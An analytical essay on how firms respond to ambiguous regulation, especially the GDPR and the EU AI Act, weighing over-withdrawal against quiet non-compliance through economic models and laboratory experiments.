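# How Firms Respond to Ambiguous AI Rules: Over-Withdrawal and Quiet Non-Compliance

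## Two ways firms respond to an unclear rule

A firm that cannot tell what a law requires may withdraw a product that the law would have allowed, or it may keep selling the product without meeting the requirement. Governments that regulate AI have to consider both responses, because much of what they require of AI companies depends on terms such as "adequate" or "sufficiently detailed", which courts and regulators have barely begun to define.

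Firms responded to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in both ways. When it took effect on 25 May 2018, the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and other US newspapers blocked European readers (Euronews, *US newspaper websites blocked in EU after missing GDPR deadline*, 2018). Many other websites stayed open to Europeans and tracked them, relying on consent banners that violated the GDPR.

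A rule is ambiguous when even a firm with good lawyers cannot predict what the rule requires. Withdrawal means removing a product from a jurisdiction, delaying its launch there, or never launching it there. Firms often withdraw by geo-blocking, which means refusing service to users in a territory through technical means or licence terms. Quiet non-compliance means staying in the market and not doing what the rule requires, without saying so.

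### The GDPR, the AI Act and China's regulator

The GDPR governs what organisations may do with personal data. It applies to companies outside Europe when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Much of the text is general. Consent, for example, must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and each company has to work out what that means for design details such as the colour of a button. The GDPR also matters for AI. The law firm Gerrish Legal, writing in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), observed in May 2026 that European enforcement against AI still came mostly under data protection, consumer and competition law.

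The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. It gives software that sorts job applications or scores exams as examples of "high-risk" uses, which carry heavy duties. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks, such as large language models, have separate duties. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises all these providers and can fine them up to 3 per cent of global turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

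These duties take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU moved some of the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
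| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those providers; duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, education and biometrics |
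| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The EU's legislators postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities that firms needed were all late. The standards matter most to a cautious firm because they create a safe harbour, a stated course of conduct that counts as compliance or protects against penalties. A company that follows them is presumed to conform to the Act. The nearest equivalent for general-purpose models is a voluntary code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Signatories may rely on the code to show that they comply, but it gives them less protection than the standards because it carries no presumption of conformity.

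China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is both a state agency and an office of the Communist Party. It polices online content and personal data, and since August 2023 it has also overseen generative AI services open to the public. It often orders platforms to correct their conduct, usually by a deadline, a practice called rectification. It may also name the company in public or have app stores remove its app. The underlying law often prohibits harmful content only in broad terms, so a platform may not learn exactly what it did wrong until the order arrives. A Chinese platform also cannot leave the market as easily as an American newspaper could leave Europe, because China is its home market.

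### Unclear text, unclear application, unclear enforcement

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the requirement in advance, while a standard states an aim and leaves whoever applies it later to decide what it requires. The law professor Adam Muchmore gives the classic examples of a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and a law that requires driving at a "reasonable speed" (Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*). Standards invite ambiguity, but detailed definitions can be ambiguous too. An AI system that met the AI Act's definition of "safety component" could be classed as high-risk. In the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators conceded that providers could not tell from this definition whether their systems qualified, and they rewrote it.

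A firm can understand a rule's text and still not know how it applies to its own case. The new ban on AI-generated sexual images also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators listed some possible safeguards, including refusal training and output filters, but a company may still not know whether a filter that misses one request in ten thousand is good enough. Muchmore distinguishes two kinds of doubt. A firm may not know the facts (a newspaper may not know what data its advertising partners collect), or it may know the facts but be unable to predict how a judge or an agency will apply the law to them. He thinks both are so common that unclear text matters less than people usually suppose.

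Firms can also be unsure how a rule will be enforced. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrections or fine anyone. During that year, a provider could read its duties and still have little idea what the consequences of a breach would be.

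The source of legal uncertainty affects how much it hurts a firm. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov summarise their model of a firm that cares only about its average payoff. Random variation in the chance of detection or the size of the fine does not hurt such a firm. Unclear law does hurt it if enforcers pursue the worst breaches first, because vagueness makes a breach more likely to turn out to be a bad one. People's willingness to comply also seems to depend on the source of the uncertainty. In the survey experiments of *Are all legal probabilities created equal?* (2009), students faced the same expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished), but they were less inclined to comply when the uncertainty came from imprecise law than when it came from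 patchy enforcement of a clear law.

### What a firm can do

Muchmore observes that, at some point, working out a complicated requirement costs a firm more than compliance is worth. The firm can then ignore the requirement and accept the consequences if its noncompliance "becomes known", or it can stop the activity, though real firms have more than these two choices.

Many firms comply, or at least try to. OpenAI publishes summaries of its training data and presents them as compliance with the AI Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Over-compliance means staying in the market and doing more than the rule requires, as a margin of safety. For example, a company unsure what "safety component" meant might have put a convenience feature through the whole high-risk procedure. Paper compliance means producing the document or notice without the substance behind it. An example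 would be a training data summary so general that novelists couldn't tell whether their books were included. A firm can also redesign the product to avoid the difficulty. Some US news sites did a version of this after the GDPR, offering European visitors a reduced service while other sites blocked them, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked* (2019).

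A firm that openly refuses to comply stays in the market, tells the regulator that it reads the law differently, and waits to be sued. It risks a fine, but if the case reaches judgment, the court's ruling clarifies the rule for everyone else. A quietly non-compliant firm may engage in the same conduct without telling the regulator, so the courts can't rule on it until someone finds out.

Withdrawal can be temporary or permanent, and a firm does not always know which when it begins. It can also be partial. On the day the GDPR took effect, Fortune (2018) reported that A&E Television Networks had blocked Europeans from the websites of its History and Lifetime channels but not from that of Viceland, which is aimed at a younger audience. In the same article, Julian Saunders, who runs a British company selling privacy software, pointed out that a company that blocks Europeans is still responsible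 for the data it already holds on them. A newspaper that blocked its European readers but forgot about its old subscriber files would therefore have both withdrawn and quietly broken the law.

### When a withdrawal is an over-withdrawal

Over-withdrawal happens when a firm withdraws a product from a market even though the rule, correctly read, would have allowed it on terms the firm could meet. If compliance costs more than the product earns in that market, the firm could not sensibly have met the terms, even if its engineers were able to.

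Calling a withdrawal "over-withdrawal" implies that the firm would have stayed if the rule had been clear. Scholars of free speech face a similar problem with the chilling effect, which Youn (2013) describes as the indirect effect of government action in deterring a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights. Silence alone does not establish a chilling effect, because the speaker may have had no right to say the thing. Likewise, a company that pulls a fake-nudes app from the European market is not over-withdrawing, because it is doing what the EU intends. Nor is a company that leaves because a clear rule is too expensive, since clearer drafting would not bring it back. The term also does not imply that the firm made a mistake, as leaving may have been prudent given what it knew at the time.

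The words "correctly read" are a problem in the definition because they presuppose an authoritative reading, and withdrawal tends to prevent one. A company that has left usually has no dispute with the regulator for a court to decide. Two tests partly solve this problem.

The clear-rule test is a thought experiment about a rule that is equally strict but clear. If the firm would still have left under that rule, ambiguity did not drive it out. The return test is whether the product comes back after the authorities clarify the rule without loosening it. That last condition is easy to overlook, and few real cases may meet it. The AI Omnibus clarified the definition of a safety component, but it also excluded systems that serve only convenience or user assistance and delayed the date the duties begin. If a product reaches Europe in 2027 after years of absence, any of these changes might explain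 it.

Lee Enterprises, which owns the St. Louis Post-Dispatch and other local papers across the United States, is a good case for trying both tests. It blocked European visitors in 2018. That August, Fortune (2018) reported that a company spokesperson had called the European traffic "de minimis", too small to matter, and said Lee had no plans to comply. The clear-rule test seems easy to apply here. Almost any compliance work would cost more than so few European readers bring in, so Lee would have blocked them even if the GDPR had been perfectly clear.

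But Lee also described the block as a "temporary measure" that would let it learn about the legal implications, according to the Gateway Journalism Review, so doubt about the law played some part. Whether Lee would have blocked European readers under a clear rule depends on what that rule said. Lee would have had no reason to block anyone if the rule had put local papers outside the GDPR, but it would have left if the rule had covered them. The second reading of the law seems likelier, because although a local paper in Missouri does not set out to sell anything to Europeans, the advertising trackers on its pages arguably monitor them. The return test also weakly suggests that Lee would have left under a clear rule. The Post-Dispatch was still unavailable in Madrid six months after the law took effect, but it is hard to say when the law became clear to a newspaper publisher, if it ever did.

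By contrast, the closure of Instapaper, an app for saving web articles to read later, fits the definition of over-withdrawal for the almost eleven weeks it lasted. Instapaper closed its European service on 24 May 2018, with a notice saying that it was making changes in light of the GDPR (reproduced in MacRumors, 2018). It reopened on 7 August with a revised privacy policy and six months of free premium service as an apology (Engadget, 2018). The EU had not relaxed the law in the meantime, so the GDPR did allow Instapaper on terms the company could meet. But ambiguity may have had little to do with the closure. Companies had known the timetable for almost two years, and MacRumors noted that Instapaper did not explain why it had waited until the last moment. A firm that starts late has to close or break the law for a while, even if the rules are clear.

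### Why withdrawal gets the attention

Hardly anyone would have noticed if Instapaper had stayed open for those eleven weeks with its old privacy policy, but blocked readers know at once. Joseph O'Connor, a self-described "rogue archivist", kept his own count of the American news sites that Europeans could not open. Nieman Lab's *More than 1,000 U.S. News Sites Are Still Unavailable in Europe* described the frustration of the American tourists, business travellers and expatriates among those shut out.

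Quiet non-compliance is harder to see than withdrawal because the service stays available. When the Gateway Journalism Review checked regional papers from Madrid, the site of the tiny Pinckneyville Press in Illinois opened without trouble. The paper may have complied with the GDPR or never considered it, and a reader in Madrid could not tell which. To show that a consent banner is unlawful, somebody has to examine what the site does after a visitor clicks "reject". Proving that an AI company skipped a risk assessment takes documents that the company holds. The AI Office has launched tools that help such evidence reach it: a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

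Firms' incentives also make withdrawal more visible than non-compliance. A company that leaves a market can gain from the publicity, because the missing product can be used to argue against the law, while a company that stays and ignores the law has good reason to keep quiet. Legislators therefore tend to learn early which products were lost and when, but they learn of breaches later, through audits, leaks or lawsuits, if at all. Anyone who judged an unclear law by its press coverage would probably conclude that it makes firms too cautious, and might loosen it, even though the larger problem could be that firms ignore it.

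The bias also runs partly the other way. A feature that a company never launched in Europe leaves no error page either, and the public may learn of its absence only if the company mentions it, which is most likely when the company wants to complain.

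## Economic models of when a firm complies, leaves or ignores the rule

Withdrawal is much easier to see than non-compliance, so counting cases is a poor way to learn whether an unclear rule mostly drives firms out or is mostly ignored. Economists instead model what a firm would do if it always chose the option that cost it least. Their answers depend on how unclear the rule is, how heavy the penalty is and, in the few models that let a firm leave, how much the market is worth to it.

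### How much care a firm takes

Most later work builds on *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), published through the US Federal Trade Commission. The paper considers a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the fire risk the railway runs, B(x) what it gains from running that risk (more trains, cheaper spark arresters), and L(x) the harm it can expect to cause. Society does best at the level x* where a little more risk would increase the railway's gain and the expected harm by the same amount, so that B′(x*) = L′(x*). If the law sets its limit at x* and the railway knows this, the railway runs that much risk, because running less would reduce its profit with no legal benefit and running more would mean paying for the fires.

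Now suppose that a court fixes the limit only afterwards, and the railway can only guess where. Write F(x) for the chance that the limit turns out to lie below x, which is also the chance that the railway has to pay. Its expected profit is

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

To see whether the railway wants to move away from x*, take the slope of this expression at x* and use the fact that B′ = L′ there:

P′(x*) = [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

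The railway takes too much risk if the slope is positive and is too careful if it is negative.

The [1 − F] term reflects the railway's incentive to be careless, since the court may find nothing wrong and leave the neighbours to bear the harm from the extra risk. The F′ term reflects its incentive to be cautious, since cutting its risk slightly lowers the chance that it will have to pay the whole bill, L.

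The degree of vagueness determines which of these is larger. When the railway has a fairly good idea of the limit, the possible limits cluster near x*, so a small cut in risk brings it under many of them. The reward for caution is then larger, and the railway over-complies. When the possible limits are widely scattered, the same cut brings it under only a few, so the temptation is larger and the railway under-complies. If the limits follow a normal distribution centred on x*, and harm is proportional to risk, the two forces balance when the standard deviation is about 0.8 of x*.

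In *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017), the law professor Alex Raskolnikov re-ran one of the pair's simulations and calculated how likely each choice was to be lawful. The best level of risk in this simulation is 500, and lower numbers mean more caution.

| Standard deviation of the legal limit | Risk the firm chooses | Chance that the choice is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 100% |
| 50 | 425 | 93% |
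| 100 | 407 | 82% |
| 200 | 429 | 64% |
| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

In this simulation, the court's errors are evenly spread on either side of the right answer, but they can still change how cautious the firm is. The firm is most cautious when the errors have a standard deviation of about 100. At 400, which is 0.8 of the optimum, it is only as cautious as it would be under a clear rule, and beyond that it takes more risk than the rule intends.

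Over-compliance in this model depends on the penalty jumping at the legal limit. A railway just over the limit pays for all the harm it causes, including the harm it would have caused lawfully. Calfee and Craswell show that if it paid only for the harm above the limit, a slight breach would cost almost nothing, so firms would have no reward for caution and uncertainty would only make them less careful. A ban on sales creates the same kind of jump, as does a heavy fine for even a trivial breach.

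The cliff also means that the traditionally recommended multiplier for fines is always too large. That multiplier is one divided by the chance of punishment, so a regulator who catches one offender in four quadruples the fine. Where firms are already over-complying, the right multiplier is less than one. Risk aversion makes firms over-comply even more.

### Adding the option to leave

The railway in this model has to run its trains. Raskolnikov points out that the pair never studied a firm that decides not to act, although their model could easily include one. Such a firm would work out the cheapest way to stay in the market and leave if that cost more than the market was worth.

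In a hypothetical example, a company sells a product in a country whose law requires "adequate" testing. Each unit of testing costs 1. The company expects the number of units the regulator will require to be normally distributed with a mean of 20. If the company does less testing than the regulator requires, its expected penalty is 50. The market is worth 41 to the company before testing costs and penalties.

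| Standard deviation | Expected penalty | Cheapest amount of testing if it stays | Chance of falling short | Total cost of staying | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear rule) | 50 | 20 | 0% | 20 | Stays and complies |
| 5 | 50 | 28 | 5% | 30.7 | Stays and over-complies |
| 15 | 50 | 31 | 23% | 42.6 | Leaves |
| 25 | 50 | 0 | 79% | 39.4 | Stays and does no testing |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 2% | 32.3 | Stays and over-complies |
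| 25 | 100 | 44 | 17% | 60.9 | Leaves |

An extra unit of testing is worth doing if it lowers the expected penalty by more than the 1 it costs. When the regulator's possible requirements have a standard deviation of 5, a company that has done 20 units saves about 4 by doing one more, because the requirements are bunched around 20. It keeps testing until about 28 units, where the saving falls to 1. With a standard deviation of 15, the saving at 20 units is only 1.3, but it falls so slowly that the company would go on to 31 units and still run a 23 per cent risk of the penalty. The testing and the expected penalty together cost more than the market is worth, so the company leaves. With a standard deviation of 25, no unit saves more than 0.8, so the cheapest way to stay is to test nothing and risk the penalty.

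So the same company over-complies, leaves or ignores the rule depending only on how vague the rule is. It leaves when the standard deviation is between about 13 and 22. Leaving at 15 is an over-withdrawal by the clear-rule test, because the company would have paid 20 and stayed if it had known the law required 20 units.

A company that values the market at 35 leaves over a much wider range of vagueness, from a standard deviation of about 8 to about 38. One that values it above 44 never leaves at this penalty. It over-complies until the standard deviation reaches about 17, then abruptly stops testing. The GDPR's maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company with large sales at home and few in Europe faces a heavy penalty in a market worth little to it. On these numbers, such a company is the most likely to leave.

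Doubling the fine works well on a nearly clear rule. With a standard deviation of 5, the company does two more units of testing, and staying costs it only 1.5 more. On a very vague rule, with a standard deviation of 25, the doubled fine raises the cost of staying to 60.9, and the company leaves. If legislators saw firms ignoring such a rule and raised the fine, they would drive firms out of the market without getting much more testing, except from firms with a great deal to lose by leaving.

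The illustration's standard deviation of 25 is hard to defend, because it gives a company that does no testing a 21 per cent chance of meeting the standard. Raskolnikov objects to simulations with this much uncertainty, since lawyers can usually say that making no effort will certainly fail, however vague the standard. He is right about the text of most rules, but weak enforcement produces the same behaviour without that assumption. Suppose the standard deviation is only 5, so that a company that tests nothing is almost certain to fall short, and the expected penalty is 25 because the regulator seldom investigates. Careful testing now costs 28.9 in all and doing nothing costs 25, so the company does nothing. If the law had plainly required 20 units, the company would have complied even at that low penalty. When enforcement is weak, even modest vagueness can lead a firm into quiet non-compliance.

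Firms may be more law-abiding than this arithmetic suggests. Raskolnikov notes that the chance of detection is well below 10 per cent for many uncertain tax positions, and that actual penalties are far too low to make up for it. His model implies that taxpayers in this situation should do just enough to stay out of prison. But many of them, including highly sophisticated ones, take much more cautious positions, and he says his model cannot explain why.

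### Regulators who go after the worst breaches

In the illustration, staying becomes cheaper again once the rule is very vague, because the company pays the same penalty whether it falls one unit short or twenty. In Baker and Raskolnikov's model of legal uncertainty, the chance of enforcement instead grows with the size of the shortfall. They call this targeted enforcement, and their example is an animal feedlot that must avoid being a "significant contributor of pollutants" under US water law.

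A made-up example shows why vagueness hurts such a firm. Suppose the feedlot captures 60 per cent of its waste, and the regulator is equally likely to decide that the law requires 50 or 70 per cent. If the requirement is 50, the feedlot faces no enforcement. If it is 70, the feedlot is 10 points short and, in their model, faces a 10 per cent chance of enforcement, so its average chance is 5 per cent. Now suppose the law is vaguer, and the requirement is equally likely to be 30 or 90. The average requirement is still 60, but the feedlot may now be 30 points short, and its average chance of enforcement rises to 15 per cent. The possibility of a lower requirement does not offset this, because the feedlot gets no reward for exceeding the requirement.

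Under targeted enforcement, then, each increase in vagueness makes staying in the market more expensive. It could push a firm out, but unlike in the illustration, it could never draw the firm back in to ignore the rule. The same is true when fines grow with the seriousness of the breach.

Uncertainty about inspections, by contrast, does not hurt a firm that cares only about its average payoff, so a regulator can keep its inspection plans secret without making it more expensive to stay in the market. But cutting the average inspection rate makes it cheaper to ignore the rule.

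Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton as evidence that firms dislike unclear law. Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning, and three quarters said yes. The result fits Baker and Raskolnikov's model, but it would also fit if managers simply dislike risk, and businesses could say yes without actually paying higher taxes.

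The effect reverses when a firm must get permission before it acts and the regulator approves only proposals that exceed the standard by a comfortable margin. If the feedlot needed a permit for its 60 per cent plan, the strict answers of 70 and 90 would both mean refusal, but the lenient answer of 30 would make approval much more likely than the lenient answer of 50, so the firm would gain from vagueness. An unclear standard might therefore drive away fewer firms under prior approval than under punishment afterwards, provided that firms can afford to apply.

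### Whether vagueness frightens firms into compliance

Some regulators leave a rule vague on purpose because they believe firms will be more cautious when its limits are unclear. Raskolnikov accepts that firms may make more effort under a vague rule, but he argues that it is pointless for regulators to compare that effort with an ideal amount, because most actual rules are not socially optimal and nobody knows what the optimal version would be. He looks instead at how likely the firm's conduct is to be lawful.

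The chance that the firm's conduct is lawful falls steadily as the rule gets vaguer. In the re-run simulation above, the firm runs the least risk at a standard deviation of 100, but its conduct is then only 82 per cent likely to be lawful, compared with 99 per cent at a standard deviation of 10. In another of his examples, a firm raises its effort from 0.55 under a fairly clear rule to 0.60 under a vaguer one, yet its chance of being lawful drops from 98 to 84 per cent. The testing company would also do more testing under the vague rule than under the clearer one (31 units compared with 28), but would be more likely to break the vague rule.

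These results come from simulations, and Raskolnikov does not claim to have proved them in general. The pattern broke down in nine of the forty scenarios he took from the earlier model, but only at extreme levels of uncertainty that he considers unrealistic. He also finds that clearer rules nearly always leave firms better off. This suggests that clarity would bring in some firms that had stayed out, because a firm enters a market only if it expects to gain.

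Legal advice can gradually loosen the perceived meaning of an ambiguous rule, even when the law has not changed. Raskolnikov, who has practised tax law, describes this happening with a tax rule that requires a company to transfer "substantially all" of its assets. Lawyers begin by advising that 80 per cent is probably enough. Some deals go ahead on that advice, the tax authority does not challenge them, and lawyers come to treat 80 per cent as safe and something lower as probably enough. Clients push for a lower threshold and meet no opposing pressure. In one deliberately extreme example, a position that would have had a 91 per cent chance of being lawful ends up with a 19 per cent chance. He calls this account somewhat speculative, since it rests on his experience and conversations with other experts. The drift can happen even when detection is likely, provided the regulator stays silent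 for long enough. The AI Act's requirement of a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content could be open to the same drift.

### Unknown odds

In these models, a company knows the odds that its legal position is correct, but real companies often do not. A lawyer who puts the odds at 50 per cent may privately think they could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, a preference that economists call ambiguity aversion.

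How a firm handles uncertainty about the standard deviation can change whether it stays. Suppose the testing company cannot tell whether the standard deviation is 5 or 15. If it treats the two as equally likely, the cheapest way to stay costs 36.8, and it stays. If it plans for the worse of the two, staying costs 42.6, and it leaves.

Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, uses this preference to argue that criminal law deters even people who have never read it, because they keep a safe distance from whatever might be forbidden. He sees little harm in that, since conduct close to crime is seldom useful to society. The same does not hold for AI products. A lawful hiring tool and an unlawful one may differ only in how the developer tested them, so keeping a safe distance means giving up something useful.

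It is also unclear how far the argument applies to companies. Economists usually assume that large firms care only about average payoffs, because shareholders can spread their money across many firms. But managers cannot spread their jobs that way, and Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge that managers may impose their own caution on the firm. A start-up with a single product, or a company that fears bankruptcy, probably behaves more like Stevenson's cautious citizen than like a diversified corporation.

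### When uncertainty does some good

A clear limit treats all firms on the same side of it alike, however much they gain from the activity. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, argues that some uncertainty can sort firms better. In his model, a firm either acts or abstains, and the regulator doesn't know how much the firm would gain by acting, though the firm does. The regulator sets a threshold, observes each firm imprecisely, and fines those that appear to exceed it. A firm acts if its gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator will judge it to be over the threshold.

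Lang's example is the EU's competition rules, which exempt certain restrictive agreements between firms with market shares below 30 per cent. Firm A has a 25 per cent share and little to gain from such an agreement, while Firm B has 35 per cent and a great deal to gain. If the European Commission could measure shares perfectly, A would go ahead and B would not. Because the Commission might misjudge the market, A now risks a fine and drops the idea, while B might escape one and goes ahead. He shows that society gains from both changes on average, as long as the uncertainty is not too large and the regulator has set the threshold correctly. In his numerical example, the best level of uncertainty raised social welfare by between 30 and 305 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

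Firm A's decision is an over-withdrawal because the law allowed the agreement. Lang argues that society may still be better off without the agreement, because A's small gain did not justify the harm to others. Some products that disappear under an unclear rule may be of this kind, and a count of withdrawn products would include them along with the real losses.

Firm B's decision has a less obvious downside. In this model, the firms that gain most from breaking the rule are the ones that break it. Lang assumes that, among firms that look alike to the regulator, those that gain more do not also cause more harm. That assumption is doubtful for advanced AI, where the abilities that make a model valuable, such as skill at finding software flaws, can also make it dangerous. If gain and harm go together, uncertainty keeps harmless products off the market while letting harmful ones through. Lang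 does not recommend vague laws, and he warns that uncertainty can make regulators less accountable and lead firms to waste money on safeguards and evidence.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, make a related argument about firms whose costs of care differ. Under a clear standard based on the average cost of care, nearly every firm does exactly what the standard requires, including, in their example, every firm whose costs are up to four times the average. Low-cost firms have no reason to do more, and many high-cost firms do too much. Uncertainty reduces both problems, because low-cost firms do a little extra to be safe and high-cost firms do a little less.

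They describe a second route, which they call projection. People who do not know what counts as "reasonable" care tend to infer it from their own situation. Someone who finds it easy to take care assumes it is easy for most people, and that the law therefore expects a lot. A well-funded AI laboratory might likewise assume that "adequate" testing means the kind of testing it already does, while a small developer might assume something more modest.

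The benefits of uncertainty depend on how much of it there is. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's example, a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents because almost everyone over-complies. A moderate amount lowers the cost almost to the minimum, and a large amount raises it above its level with no uncertainty. They leave out the possibility that people will give up the activity, so their model does not include the loss of products that moderate uncertainty might drive away. The testing company, for example, leaves at a moderate level of vagueness.

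### Rules and standards

The law professor Louis Kaplow changed how economists think about rules and standards with a 1992 article. In Lang's summary, a rule costs more to write than a standard, because legislators have to settle its content in advance, but less to obey and enforce. A standard is not necessarily more uncertain than a rule, because a firm with good advice may be able to predict how a judge will apply it.

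A rule is more worthwhile when many firms will face the same question, since legislators can answer it once for all of them. A standard makes more sense when legislators do not yet know where to draw the line and finding out in advance would be expensive, as is often true of new technology. Regulators and courts can then decide case by case, and their decisions gradually turn the standard into something like a rule.

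That process needs cases, and firms that leave or quietly ignore a standard produce few of them. If most firms do one or the other, a standard that legislators expected to become clearer with use could stay vague for years, and firms would keep leaving or ignoring it because it is vague. A regulator can clarify the standard by issuing guidance without waiting for a dispute, but it then has to answer the question that the legislators put off.

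### Predictions that data could test

Some of these models are hard to test outside the laboratory because researchers cannot observe the standard deviation of a firm's beliefs. In the laboratory, experimenters can set it themselves. Several predictions, however, concern things researchers can observe.

The prediction about which firms leave is probably the easiest to check. When the same unclear rule covers many firms, they should leave if they earn little in the jurisdiction compared with the penalty they risk, and stay if they earn a lot. The GDPR allows this comparison between newspapers with few European readers and large technology companies with millions of European users. But a clear, expensive rule would also drive out firms that earn little, so the pattern is evidence about ambiguity only if firms of similar size leave more often where the rule is less clear.

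Clarifying the rule offers a better test than the return test, which covers only firms that left. Firms that stayed should also respond to a clearer rule, and those that had over-complied should do a little less. If vagueness was behind quiet non-compliance, breaches should fall after the clarification, even if the regulator inspects no more often than before. If breaches fall only when inspections increase, weak enforcement was the main cause. Researchers would need cases where guidance and enforcement changed at different times, but regulators often change both at once.

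Raising the maximum fine should also lead more firms to comply and few to leave when the duty is fairly clear. When the duty is very vague, a higher fine should instead lead some firms that had been ignoring the duty to leave. This could be tested within a single law, because the same increase often applies to both clear and vague duties.

Raskolnikov's account of legal advice implies that firms will interpret a vague duty more loosely each year that the regulator says nothing. This could be tested by checking whether the same company's mandatory publications, such as the AI Act's summaries of training content, become less detailed over time. Companies might also cut detail because they have learned that nobody reads the summaries, so the test would be most convincing for companies that regulators are known to watch.

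Lang's claim that uncertainty can raise welfare is the hardest to test, because it depends on how much harm a product would have done in a market it never entered. Researchers can still check part of his mechanism. If it is right, firms that withdraw clearly lawful products should be those with the least to gain from staying, and firms that keep selling probably unlawful products should be those with the most to gain. Company accounts can be used to estimate roughly what a market is worth to a firm, but deciding which products were lawful requires an authoritative reading of the rule, which unclear rules tend to lack.

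## Laboratory experiments on vague rules

In laboratory experiments, researchers can control how vague a rule is and observe every choice people make under it, but the subjects are mostly students or online volunteers playing for little or no money.

### The Jena experiment

Economic models predict that a slightly vague limit makes people more careful than the law requires, and that a very vague one makes them less careful. Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016) tested this directly in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, a University of Jena working paper. Subjects chose how much of an activity to undertake, and a threshold controlled by the experimenters represented the legal limit. The experimenters varied how widely the threshold could move. They compared each choice with the best one under an efficient standard, counting less activity as over-compliance and more as under-compliance.

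As the threshold became more variable, subjects' activity first fell below the best level and then rose above it. Calfee and Craswell predicted this U-shaped pattern for their railway.

The experiment and the railway example match less closely on how long caution lasts as a rule gets vaguer. Hoeppner and Lyhs found over-compliance only at low variability, while the railway keeps over-complying until it has only a rough idea where the limit lies. Both ranges depend on the payoffs, so they are hard to compare exactly. Still, a regulator who keeps a rule vague to frighten firms into caution is relying on the left-hand side of the U, which may cover only a small range of vagueness.

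Compliant choices also became gradually rarer as variability rose, much as the chance of acting lawfully falls in Raskolnikov's simulations. The experimenters concluded that even minimal variability made individual behaviour so erratic that the standard stopped coordinating what people did. The models can't explain this, because in them identical firms facing identical odds make the same choice. Average behaviour can look mildly cautious even when some people do far too little and others do far too much. If companies are like these subjects, a single vague rule could produce excessive caution in some firms and plain breaches by others in the same position.

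Subjects who gave up guessing where the limit was would produce the same rise in the U-shape, so it does not show that subjects reasoned as the model assumes.

### Vagueness as an excuse

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) studied how people respond to an unclear rule when nobody will punish them for breaking it, in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. In the main experiment, 1,620 people each moved a circle across a screen to a traffic light and then over a finish line. They started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second. The instructions gave the rule as waiting until the light turned green, and participants knew there was no penalty for breaking it. In the clear version, the light went from red to green after 12 seconds. In the ambiguous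 version, it turned yellow after 9 seconds and green after 12.

In the clear version, 58 per cent of people waited for green, compared with 39 per cent in the ambiguous version, so about a third of those who would otherwise have waited went early. The whole difference came from people who moved on yellow, which saved them up to three seconds, or 15 pence. The share who ran the red light immediately, which saved 50 pence, was the same in both versions.

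This rule may not have been ambiguous. The instructions said to wait for green, and yellow is not green, although Americans are not used to seeing a yellow light between red and green. A company wondering whether its testing is "adequate" usually has more reason for doubt. The design also could not have produced over-compliance. Participants faced no penalty, so they had no reason to leave a margin of safety, and waiting past green only cost them money.

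But the yellow light does seem to have worked as an excuse. In a second experiment, Molleman and colleagues asked 1,606 other people to rate how socially appropriate each choice was, with a £1 bonus if their rating matched that of a randomly chosen participant. The bonus rewarded people for reporting the common opinion instead of their own. Participants disapproved less of moving at 9 seconds when the light was yellow then.

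Some participants first saw an earlier player's recorded moves, and this also affected compliance. In the clear version, compliance fell from 58 to 47 per cent if that player had run the red light at once, and to 39 per cent if the player had waited 9 seconds before running it. Seeing a player who waited for green raised it only slightly, to 64 per cent. Combining the yellow light with a player who moved on yellow reduced compliance no more than either did alone. Molleman and colleagues conclude that many people comply until they find a justification for not doing so, and that one justification is enough. In the combination with the lowest compliance, 31 per cent still waited.

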